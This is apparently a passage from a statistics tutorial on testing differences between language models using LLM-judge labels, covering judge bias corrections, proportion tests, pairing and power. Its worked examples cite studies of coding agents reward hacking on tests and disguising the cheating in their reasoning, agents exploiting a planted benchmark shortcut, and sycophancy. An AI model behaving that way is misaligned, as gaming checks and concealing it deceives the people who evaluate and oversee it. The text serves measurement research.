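The judge's labels give an 8-point difference where none exists. With 100 responses per group, this gap has a p-value of about 0.20, and the researcher would probably drop the hypothesis. With 1,000 per group, p is about 0.00005, and with 10,000 it is below 10⁻³⁰.

The test correctly detects that the judge says yes more often to group A's responses, and a larger sample makes this more certain. But a p-value can't distinguish a difference between the models from a difference in how the judge reads their responses. Hiding which model wrote each response doesn't help, because the judge is reacting to the text.

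Length is a plausible cause of such errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added harmless padding to responses and measured how much this biased the judges. Its bias index was 0.547 for a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for MiniMax. Better judges reduce the problem, but their error rates may still differ between two groups of models whose responses differ in length.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a judge's error rates differed between models on real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and judges labelled each response correct or incorrect. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but labels from one judge, Mistral Large, made it appear less accurate by 12.7 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3). A second judge also wrongly rated Gemma as less accurate.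 For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its labels for Gemma were close to guesses.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine labels lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, then used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models they tested led to a different conclusion from human labels about 31% of the time, and labels from small models did so about half the time. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The 31% may slightly overstate the error rate, because wrong conclusions were most common when p-values were near 0.05, where conclusions from human labels are also unstable.

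The same study gives a reason to choose the judge and its instructions before opening the validation set. By choosing among the models and a handful of reworded prompts, a researcher could have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and reversed the measured direction of the effect for 68.3% of the hypotheses with one.

### Correcting the labels

A program can check some properties without a judge, by counting tables, question marks or words. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the Gemini table finding this way. They also measured response lengths directly when their software reported that one model's responses were much shorter.

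For other properties, the basic remedy is to have people label a random sample of responses from each group. The sample has to be random because labelling only the clear cases would reveal nothing about the judge's errors on the others. It has to include responses the judge labelled no as well as yes. The people labelling should also not know the source of each response.

The researcher can then compare the human labels alone, without the judge's. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels often protected better against false positives than 100,000 machine labels. The false-positive rate was around 10% with the human labels, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without correction. However, using only the human labels gives less precise estimates. Two methods are designed to improve precision by combining the human labels with the judge's.

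The first, the Rogan–Gladen correction, solves the equation for the observed rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The human-labelled sample supplies estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In the example with unequal errors, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.20 for group A and (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.20 for group B, so the correction removes the false difference.

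This correction works only if the researcher estimates the error rates separately for each group. Pooling the two groups' human labels would give a specificity of about 0.90 for both. The corrected rates would then be 25% and 15%, and the false gap would grow from 8 points to 10. Fiedler saw the same thing in the biology test, where correcting with one set of error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 points to 33.

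Prediction-powered inference, the second method, doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's rate is from the human rate in the labelled sample and subtracts that amount from the judge's rate in the full set:

corrected rate = judge's rate in full set − (judge's rate in sample − human rate in sample)

In the example, the judge's rate is 10 points too high in group A's sample and 2 points too high in group B's. Subtracting these errors from 30% and 22% gives 20% for both groups.

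A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets:

corrected rate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in full set − judge's rate in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the previous formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of each method. The table applies its formulas to the example, where each group has 1,000 judge-labelled responses and another 100 that both the judge and a person label. The true difference is zero.

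| Method | Expected difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 8 | 2.0 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 5.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | about 0 | 5.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | 4.8 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0 | 4.0 |

The uncorrected labels appear to give the most precise estimates, but they are the only ones that mislead. With PPI++, 100 human labels per group give about the same precision as 200 without the judge. The Rogan–Gladen correction does slightly worse than using the human labels alone, because it divides by a number below 1, which magnifies the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be worthwhile, even with unlimited machine labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes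 between chatbot responses, was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has one advantage over prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the property is more common in the human-labelled responses than in the validation set, if the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference is biased in that case. A researcher who picks the responses for human labelling at random from each group's validation responses avoids this problem and can use PPI++.

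In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) collected 491 episodes in which a coding model cheated on its tests. They used three other models to judge whether the coding model's written reasoning concealed or disguised the cheating. The rate was 30.1% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, 34.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35.4% with GPT-5.5. All three judged the same episodes with the same instructions, so the choice of judge alone changed the rate by up to 5.3 percentage points.

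A person then labelled a random 150 of the episodes without seeing the judges' answers and found deception in 36 of them (24.0%). This person disagreed with Claude on 10 episodes, which is 93.3% agreement (kappa 0.83), and agreed with the other two judges on 89.3% and 87.3%. The kappa implies that Claude labelled roughly 44 of the 150 episodes as deceptive, so nearly all of its errors were false positives. Its rate on the sample was about 5 points too high, and subtracting this from 30.1% gives a corrected rate of about 25%.

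So a judge can agree with a person 93% of the time and still overstate a rate by a fifth. A researcher comparing this model with another would also need a person to check the judge's decisions on the second model's responses, because the judge's rate there might be accurate or 10 percentage points too high.

Checking whether the judge's errors differ between the groups, and correcting them only if they do, is unreliable because small samples often miss such differences. In the example, 100 human labels per group would include about 80 responses without the property. A test on these would detect the gap between false-positive rates of 5% and 15% only a little more than half the time. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the judges' quality did not differ significantly between the two models, but the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.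 Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels for each model gave intervals that included the true difference.

Even PPI++ is unreliable when the judge is very inaccurate. In the biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points, about three times the true figure. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim when these rates are low or unequal.

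Correction also makes real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues found that the methods they tested reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the number of human labels in advance. With the 4-point standard error in the table, a test at the 0.05 cut-off would miss a real difference of 8 points about half the time.

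## Comparing two proportions and obtaining a p-value

Once the judge has labelled the validation responses, the researcher has a count for each group, which in the running example is 34 of 100 for group A and 22 of 100 for group B. Several standard tests estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap of at least 12 points, and their p-values for these counts range from 0.03 to 0.08. We assume for now that the labels are correct and that each of the 200 responses answers a different prompt.

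### The z-test by hand

The z-test divides the observed gap by its standard error. Under the null hypothesis both groups have the same underlying rate, and the best estimate of that rate pools all the responses:

(34 + 22) / 200 = 0.28

A yes-or-no label with rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n such labels has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When we subtract one group's average from the other's, the two variances add up, so the standard error of the gap is

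√(0.28 × 0.72 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.0635

and the test statistic is

z = 0.12 / 0.0635 ≈ 1.89

The last step uses the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. On that curve, 2.9% of the area lies more than 1.89 standard errors above the centre, and another 2.9% lies more than 1.89 standard errors below it. The p-value is therefore 0.059 for a two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction, and 0.029 for a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction.

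Many researchers use a t-test instead, coding "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The t-test estimates the variance from the spread of the data within each group and compares the result with a slightly wider curve, which allows for the error in that estimate. On 0/1 labels the two tests are almost the same. If N is the total number of responses,

t = z × √((N − 2) / (N − z²))

which gives 1.90 here, with a two-sided p-value of 0.059. The t-test is more useful when the labels take values between 0 and 1, because p(1 − p) is then no longer the variance. Zhong and colleagues used a one-sided t-test for this reason in the D5 study, where each label was the average of three people's certainty ratings.

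A one-sample test compares one group's rate with a fixed number. Madras and colleagues use it to test hypotheses about single models, such as whether summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words more than 20% of the time. The fixed number has to come from the claim, not from another sample. If a researcher tested group A's 34% against group B's 22% as though the 22% were fixed, the p-value would be 0.004. This is much too small because group B's rate is itself an estimate from only 100 responses.

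### A range of plausible differences

A p-value does not show how large the difference might be. A 95% confidence interval does, by giving a range calculated with a method that captures the true difference in 95% of repeated studies. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed gap. It uses each group's own rate, because it does not assume that the rates are equal:

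√(0.34 × 0.66 / 100 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 100) ≈ 0.0629

0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.0629 = −0.003 to 0.243

The data are therefore compatible with a difference anywhere from almost zero (−0.3 points) to very large (+24.3 points). The interval just includes zero, which is consistent with a two-sided p-value just above 0.05. Reporting only "not significant" would hide that most of the interval lies well above zero.

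### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test answers the same question without assuming a bell curve. For the running example it works as follows:

1. Record the observed gap, 12 points.
2. Put all 200 labels into one pile, which contains 56 yeses and 144 noes.
3. Shuffle the pile, deal 100 labels to an imaginary group A and 100 to an imaginary group B, and record the gap between them.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 10,000.
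5. Count the shuffles with a gap of at least 12 points in either direction. Add one to this count and to the number of shuffles, so that the real data count as one possible arrangement, and divide.

If the groups do not differ, a label is equally likely to come from either group, so the real arrangement is one of many equally likely shuffles. About 830 of the 10,000 shuffles will have a gap of 12 points or more, so the p-value is about 0.083.

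The method works for almost any measure of difference. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar use it in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* to compare whole responses without specifying a property to test. They draw the same number of responses from each of two sources, which can be two models or one model with two prompts. They measure how similar the responses are within one source and across the two. Their test statistic is the discrepancy between these two sets of similarities, and they reshuffle the pooled responses to estimate how large it would be by chance. When they compared eight models with a reference model, the p-values ranged from 0.02 to 0.67. A small p-value shows that two models respond differently but not how, so it cannot validate a proposer's description of the difference.

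For yes-or-no labels, a formula can replace the shuffling. The probability that a random deal gives exactly x of the 56 yeses to group A is

C(100, x) × C(100, 56 − x) / C(200, 56)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the probabilities of all deals at least as extreme as the observed one gives Fisher's exact test. Group A receives 34 or more yeses in 4.1% of deals and 22 or fewer in another 4.1%, so the two-sided p-value is 0.083.

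### Why the answers differ

Fisher's p-value is larger than the z-test's because the gap between the groups can take only certain values. With 56 yeses in total, each extra yes in group A means one fewer in group B, so the gap can be 10, 12 or 14 points but nothing in between. A gap of exactly 12 points in group A's favour has a probability of 2.1%. Fisher's test counts all of that probability as "at least as extreme", while the z-test uses a smooth curve as an approximation and in effect counts about half. A *continuity correction* makes the z-test count from 11 points instead of 12, which raises its p-value to 0.083, the same as Fisher's.

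Fisher's test conditions on the total, so it considers only experiments with exactly 56 yeses. The researcher set the size of each group but not this total, and repeating the experiment might produce 50 or 61. The usual justification for conditioning is that the total contains almost no information about which group has the higher rate. However, conditioning leaves fewer possible results, which makes the test cautious.

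The two tests can lead to different verdicts at the same 5% cut-off. If one more of group A's responses had contained a clarifying question, the counts would have been 35 and 22, and the two-sided p-value would have been 0.042 from the z-test and 0.060 from Fisher's test. Among experiments with 57 yeses in total and no real difference, the z-test would raise a false alarm 6.0% of the time and Fisher's test 2.8%. With 56 yeses, both would do so 4.0% of the time. The z-test is therefore sometimes slightly too lenient, while Fisher's test never is but is often stricter than the researcher intended.

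| Test on 34 against 22 | Two-sided p-value | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| z-test | 0.059 | 0.029 |
| t-test | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.083 | 0.041 |

All three one-sided p-values are below 0.05 and all three two-sided p-values are above it, so for these counts, whether the test is one-sided or two-sided matters more than which test is used. Choosing the direction after seeing the data also doubles the false-alarm rate. Running both the z-test and Fisher's test and reporting the smaller p-value hardly changes that rate, because the z-test nearly always gives the smaller one. Still, a researcher who chooses both the direction and the test in advance doesn't have to justify reporting a result of 35 against 22 with one test and not the other.

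With large samples, the steps become tiny and the tests give similar results. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), a study of simulated scam conversations between language models, reports a difference with a z-test p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and a consistent result from Fisher's test. It also gives a confidence interval for each rate, because even modest differences become significant in a dataset that large.

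### Rare properties and small samples

The normal approximation is least reliable when a property is very rare or nearly universal. Suppose that 5 of group A's 100 responses mention a competitor's product and none of group B's 100 do. The z-test gives p = 0.024 and Fisher's test gives p = 0.059. Five mentions can be split between two groups in only six ways, so a smooth normal curve approximates the distribution poorly. Fisher's test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.05 here, because 5 to 0 is already the most extreme split.

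The simple confidence interval has a related fault. Group B's observed rate is 0%, so the formula sets its variance to zero, even though 100 responses can't prove that group B never mentions a competitor. The resulting interval, 0.7 to 9.3 points, reflects only group A's uncertainty.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value by simulating 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval for one model's rate contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. With fewer questions, both this interval and the simple interval for the difference between two models did much worse. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times, also performed badly, because if all 100 observed answers are "no", every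 resampled answer is "no" too.

The shortfall at 100 questions is an average that includes rates close to 0 and 1, where the width of the simple interval shrinks towards zero. At rates of 22% and 34%, this is a minor problem. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the simple interval is safe, because it depends on the situation. They recommend always using a better method, since it takes no extra effort and gives the same answer when the sample is large.

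One such method is Newcombe's interval, which starts with a Wilson interval for each group. The Wilson interval contains every rate that a z-test on that group alone would not reject, so it cannot extend below 0% or collapse to a point. In the running example it runs from 25.5% to 43.7% for group A and from 15.0% to 31.1% for group B. For the lower end of the difference, Newcombe's method combines the distance from group A's observed rate down to its lower limit with the distance from group B's observed rate up to its upper limit:

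12 − √((34 − 25.5)² + (31.1 − 22)²) ≈ −0.5

The upper end uses the other two limits and comes to 24.0 points. The Agresti–Caffo interval is easier to calculate by hand. The researcher adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to each group, making the counts 35 of 102 and 23 of 102, and then applies the simple formula. The resulting interval also runs from −0.5 to 24.0 points.

The Newcombe and Agresti–Caffo intervals are both close to the simple interval here, but not in the example with 5 mentions against none. In that example, Newcombe's interval runs from 0.3 to 11.2 points and the Agresti–Caffo interval from just below zero to 9.9. Only the second includes zero, and this difference reflects how little five mentions can establish.

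Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian interval, partly because Newcombe's takes more work to program. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each possible rate is before any data are seen, and updates it using the data. Their prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible for each model. In the running example, the analysis gives almost the same interval as Newcombe's and a probability of about 97% that group A's underlying rate is higher than group B's.

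That 97% looks like what people wrongly think a p-value gives them, but it depends on the prior. Before any data, a prior that treats every pair of rates as equally plausible assigns an 81% chance that the groups differ by more than 10 points and no chance that they are exactly equal. That fits machine-written hypotheses poorly, because many of them are false. The prior barely distorts the interval, but it makes the 97% too high for a claim from a proposer with a poor record.

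### When both groups answer the same prompts

The tests so far assume that the two groups' responses are unrelated. If both groups answered the same 100 prompts, as they should where possible, the responses come in pairs. A vague prompt makes a clarifying question more likely from either group. Comparing the groups prompt by prompt removes the variation caused by the prompts.

Suppose that the 100 prompts divide as follows:

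| | Group B asks | Group B does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A asks** | 14 | 20 |
| **Group A does not ask** | 8 | 58 |

The rates are still 34% and 22%. The 72 prompts on which the groups agree provide no evidence about which group asks more often. On the other 28, only one group asks. Under the null hypothesis, that group is equally likely to be A or B, so McNemar's exact test treats the 28 prompts as tosses of a fair coin and calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8. The chance of 20 or more heads is 1.8%, and doubling it to cover both directions gives p = 0.036.

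The same rates give a p-value of 0.059 or 0.083 when the prompts differ and 0.036 when they match in this way. With matched prompts, the standard error of the gap falls from 6.3 to 5.2 points, and the simple 95% interval becomes 1.9 to 22.1 points.

The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the prompts influence both groups. If the groups' behaviour were unrelated, both would ask a question on about 7 prompts (0.34 × 0.22 × 100), only A would ask on 27, and only B on 15. McNemar's p-value would then be about 0.09, so pairing would gain nothing. In the most favourable case, group A asks on every prompt where group B does and on 12 others, and the p-value is 0.0005. If the groups never ask on the same prompt, it is about 0.14. Readers can't distinguish these cases from "34% against 22%" alone, so a paired study should publish all four counts (both groups ask, only A, only B, neither).

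*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. Its AI agents worked on machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on hidden data. Each agent worked both with ordinary instructions and with an added rule against such shortcuts. The pairs compare two prompts given to the same models rather than two groups of models, but the arithmetic is the same.

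They matched runs by model, type of task, dataset size and the random seed that generated the data, and kept the pairs where their two judges agreed on both runs. In 282 of the 552 pairs, the agent cheated under both prompts, and in 188 it cheated under neither. It cheated only under the ordinary prompt in 55 pairs, and only under the prompt with the rule in 27. The cheating rate was 61.1% under the ordinary prompt and 56.0% under the prompt with the rule, a difference of 5.1 percentage points.

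An ordinary z-test on these rates gives a p-value of about 0.09. McNemar's test uses only the 82 pairs whose outcomes differed between the prompts and gives a p-value of 0.002 to 0.003, depending on whether the test is exact or approximate. The shortcut was so common on some tasks, and with some models, that most pairs had the same outcome under both prompts. Without pairing, a study would need more than three times as many runs to measure the difference with the same precision.

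Prasad and colleagues used a sign-flip test, the paired version of a permutation test. It randomly swaps the "ordinary" and "rule" labels within pairs and checks how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. For independent yes-or-no pairs, doing this for every possible set of swaps gives McNemar's exact p-value. Seven agents worked on each generated dataset, so their results are not independent. Prasad and colleagues therefore swapped the labels of all runs on a dataset together. Their p-value for the overall reduction was 0.001. McNemar's test on the 552 pairs does not account for this dependence, so its p-value is only a rough guide. The same problem would arise with several responses to the same prompt.

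### Numeric scores

When the judge gives scores instead of yes-or-no labels, there are no proportions to compare. The Mann–Whitney test can compare the two models' scores using only their order. A t-test could compare average scores, but it would treat the step from 10 to 20 as equal to the step from 80 to 90, and the judge may not use the scale that way.

The test compares every response from group A with every response from group B and counts how often A's score is higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose group A's scores are 80, 60 and 30, and group B's are 60, 40 and 20. The 80 is higher than all three of B's scores, the 60 is higher than two and ties with one, and the 30 is higher than one. The total is 3 + 2.5 + 1 = 6.5 out of nine comparisons, or about 0.72.

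This fraction is the AUC, short for "area under the curve", a name that comes from a graph used to assess classifiers. It estimates the probability that a random response from group A outscores a random one from group B, with ties again counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher, and an AUC of 1 means that every response in A outscores every response in B. Pope and colleagues, who validate each hypothesis with a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, give the standard error of the AUC when the groups do not differ and no scores are tied:

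√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

where m and n are the numbers of responses in the two groups. With 100 in each, this is 0.041, so the AUC has to reach about 0.57 for a one-sided p-value of 0.05.

Yes-or-no labels can be treated as scores of 0 or 1. The AUC then equals the classification accuracy described earlier, 0.56 in the running example. Most of the comparisons are ties, so chance variation is smaller than the formula above gives. Standard software corrects for this, and the test then gives a two-sided p-value of 0.059, the same as the z-test. The correction also matters for numeric scores when a judge uses only a few points on its scale.

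A difference can be statistically significant but weak. For the model modified to forget the Harry Potter books, Pope and colleagues used 400 scored responses per hypothesis, and the roughly 10 hypotheses that passed had an average AUC of 0.59. That is about three standard errors above 0.5, so chance is unlikely to explain a typical result. But someone using the scores to decide which of two responses came from the modified model would be right only 59% of the time.

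The Mann–Whitney test can also miss a difference when neither group tends to score higher. If half of group A's responses score 0 and half score 100, while all of group B's score 50, the AUC is exactly 0.5 even though the groups share no scores. The difference would be obvious from the distribution of scores. When both groups answer the same prompts, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on the difference within each pair, replaces the Mann–Whitney test.

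### A one-point rule

Some systems use no significance test. Jiang and colleagues counted a hypothesis as valid if the judge's labels showed a difference of more than one percentage point. They used 1,000 chat prompts for most comparisons and 2,000 programming prompts for the rest. Several of the hypotheses they counted as valid had differences between 1.1 and 1.7 points.

Whether a difference of one percentage point is large depends on how common the property is. The table shows the differences that chance alone would produce between two models that behave identically, with 1,000 responses each. The calculation treats the prompts as unrelated.

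| Rate in both models | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed for two-sided p = 0.05 (points) | Chance of a gap above one point in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 32% |
| 28% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 30% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 22% |
| 2% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5% |

For a property as common as clarifying questions in the running example, the one-point threshold is only half a standard error, so nearly a third of false hypotheses would pass. For a property found in about 1% of responses, a one-point gap would be hard to explain by chance. Because the models answered the same prompts, the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, but pairing would have to reduce them a great deal to make a one-point gap convincing at a rate of 28%.

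The rule is stricter when it compares one model with many. For Grok-4, Jiang and colleagues subtracted the highest rate among nine other models rather than the average. If all ten models had the same underlying rate of 28%, a given model's measured rate would exceed the highest of the other nine by more than one point only about 3% of the time. The 30% chance applies to their comparisons of two models, such as LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B, the model it was built from. One valid hypothesis from that comparison is that LLaVA-Next produces garbled characters more often, by 1.3 points. This difference could easily be real if such characters are rare, but we can't tell from the size of the gap alone.

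Grok-4's 20-point lead in clarifying ambiguities is about nine standard errors even at a rate of 50%, where the standard error is largest, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation. A significance test would mainly remove some of the small findings.

A minimum gap is still useful alongside a test. With 100,000 responses per model and rates near 28%, a gap of half a percentage point would have a p-value of about 0.01, but few users would notice it. A researcher who cares only about gaps above one point can require the whole confidence interval to lie above one point. With 1,000 responses per model and similar rates, the observed gap would then have to be at least about five points.

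## What about a hundred validation items can show

"A hundred validation items" can mean 100 responses from each group, 50 from each, or 100 prompts that both groups answer. Samples of roughly this size are common. Pope and colleagues used 80 to 400 judgments per hypothesis, and Madras and colleagues ran replications with 100 queries. A hundred items can establish a large difference in a common behaviour, but they usually give weak evidence for differences of ten points or less, or for differences in rare behaviours, even when the result is statistically significant.

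### How large the gap has to be

Chance variation in the gap between two groups is greatest when a property occurs in about half of all responses. The standard error of the gap is then 7.1 percentage points with 100 responses per group and 10 points with 50. To reach a two-sided p-value of 0.05, the observed gap must be 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points with 100 responses per group and about 20 points with 50.

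The distinction also matters in the running example. If the researcher had labelled only 50 responses per group and found the same rates, with 17 clarifying questions in group A and 11 in group B, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.18 instead of 0.059.

A test with 100 responses per group would miss a true 14-point gap in about half of all studies, because the observed gap falls below the true one about half the time. For 80% power, the usual target, the true gap has to be about 20 points with 100 responses per group and about 28 points with 50.

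Giving both groups the same prompts lowers these figures. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, calculates that 100 pairs give 80% power to detect an average difference of 0.28 standard deviations. In the paired version of the running example, where only group A asked a question on 20 prompts and only group B did on 8, the standard deviation of the paired differences is √(0.20 + 0.08 − 0.12²), or about 0.52. The detectable gap is therefore about 14 percentage points, compared with about 18 if the groups had answered different prompts. Correcting for all 666 pairwise comparisons among the audit's 37 models raises its detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

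### How many responses a test needs

To choose a sample size, the researcher works backwards from the smallest gap worth detecting. A significant result needs an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap varies around the true one, and it stays above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true gap 80% of the time. The true gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. If a and b are the two groups' true rates, the standard error is

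√((a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / n)

Setting a − b equal to 2.8 times this and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (a − b)²

For true rates of 34% and 22%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.396 / 0.0144, or about 216 responses per group. The running example had fewer than half as many. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True rates | Gap (points) | Responses per group, 80% power | Responses per group, 90% power |
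|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 35% | 30 | 40 | 53 |
| 60% and 40% | 20 | 95 | 130 |
| 34% and 22% | 12 | 220 | 290 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 | 390 | 520 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 5 | 1,570 | 2,100 |
| 51% and 49% | 2 | 9,800 | 13,100 |
| 5% and 2% | 3 | 590 | 780 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5 | 4,670 | 6,250 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of responses needed. A 3-point gap takes fewer responses when the rates are 5% and 2% than when both are near 50%, because the measured rate of a rare property varies less by chance. The last two rows are best read as minimums, because the formula relies on the normal approximation. Detecting a difference between 5% and 2% with Fisher's exact test, for instance, takes about 650 responses per group instead of 590.

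*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) applies the same reasoning to complete benchmark runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Detecting a 2-percentage-point improvement in the share of tasks solved required 9 runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%.

Some studies express the gap as Cohen's h, which puts common and rare properties on one scale:

h = 2 arcsin √a − 2 arcsin √b

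Near 50%, a Cohen's h of 0.20 is a gap of about 10 points. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, in six models. It used 200 responses per condition for each model, which gave 80% power to detect an h of 0.28 or more. Detecting an h of 0.20 with the same power would have taken about 393 responses per condition. Pooled across the models, with 1,200 responses per condition, the difference was 12.8 points (z = 5.72). Power for the individual models was only 42% to 80%, so a test on one model could easily have missed a difference that was clear in the pooled data.

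A researcher who gets 34 against 22 may want to label another 100 responses per group and test all 400 together. An unplanned second test raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 8%, and testing five times raises it to 14%. If the researcher plans two equally spaced tests from the start, a p-value cut-off of about 0.03 at each keeps the overall rate at 5%.

### What low power does to a significant result

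Tests on small samples miss real differences and exaggerate the ones they detect. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) recommends calculating two quantities besides power. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true difference. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction.

The table applies their method to 100 responses per group, with rates near 50% and a two-sided test.

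| True gap (points) | Power | Average significant gap (points) | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 17 | 8.3 | 21% |
| 5 | 11% | 17 | 3.4 | 4% |
| 10 | 29% | 18 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 81% | 22 | 1.1 | almost none |

The average observed gap among significant results is nearly the same whether the true gap is 2, 5 or 10 points, because only observed gaps of 14 points or more can reach significance. Every significant result therefore overestimates true gaps of these sizes. A significant difference of 17 points gives little idea of whether the true difference is 2 points or 10.

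One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study with almost the same precision as a comparison using 100 responses per group. In it, Durante and colleagues found that voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between women at different stages of their menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035 and a standard error of about 8 points. Because election polls vary so little during a campaign, Gelman and Carlin thought a 2-point difference was at the upper end of what was plausible. If the true difference were 2 points, such a study would have 6% power. Its significant results would overstate the difference almost tenfold on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

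The calculation is only as accurate as the assumed true difference, which Gelman and Carlin say must come from outside the study. Suppose a pilot with 100 responses per group finds an 18-point gap when the true gap is 10 points. A researcher who plans the next study around the 18-point gap will collect about 117 responses per group and expect 80% power, but the actual power will be about 33%. The D5 researchers had a similar problem when they based their human test on the machine's inflated differences.

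There is little outside evidence about a behaviour that a proposer has only just described. The human-rated differences for D5's 13 validated discoveries averaged 12 points, but that average is probably too high as well, because those discoveries had passed a significance test. The researcher can run the calculation for several plausible gaps and see whether the conclusion changes.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that sign and exaggeration errors are of little help in designing studies or interpreting results, and recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. This is more direct for a company that will act only on gaps above 5 points. With 100 responses per group and rates near 50%, a one-sided test would need an observed gap of about 17 points to show that the true gap exceeds 5. But an estimate that passes this test is still likely to be too high, so Gelman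 and Carlin's warning still applies for readers who want to know the size of the difference.

Low power also raises the share of significant results that are false. Suppose a proposer writes 100 hypotheses, of which 20 describe real 10-point gaps and 80 describe differences that don't exist. With 100 responses per group, about 6 of the 20 true hypotheses and 4 of the 80 false ones will reach significance, so about 40% of the significant results will be false. With 390 responses per group, about 16 true hypotheses and 4 false ones would reach significance, and the false share would drop to about 20%.

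This calculation counts significant gaps in either direction. A researcher who accepts only gaps in the predicted direction would expect 2 false results instead of 4, which lowers the share of false results at 100 responses per group to about a quarter. However, this rule also excludes real differences in the opposite direction.

In *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) calculate the odds, before the data come in, that a significant result will be correct. These are the power divided by the significance level, multiplied by the odds that the hypothesis was true to begin with. In the example, 0.29 / 0.05 is about 6 and the starting odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, so the odds that a significant result will be correct are about 1.5 to 1. A power of 80% would raise those odds to 4 to 1.

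### How much evidence a p-value near 0.05 provides

These odds are an average over all significant results, including some with very small p-values, so a result that only just passes is weaker evidence than average.

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, calculated how much weaker. If there is no difference, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If there is a difference, small p-values are more likely than large ones. They describe this second pattern with a family of curves, k × p^(k−1), where k lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values of k pile up more of the p-values near zero. For any observed p-value, one curve in the family makes it as likely as possible. Choosing that curve gives the upper limit on the odds in favour of a difference:

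maximum odds = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

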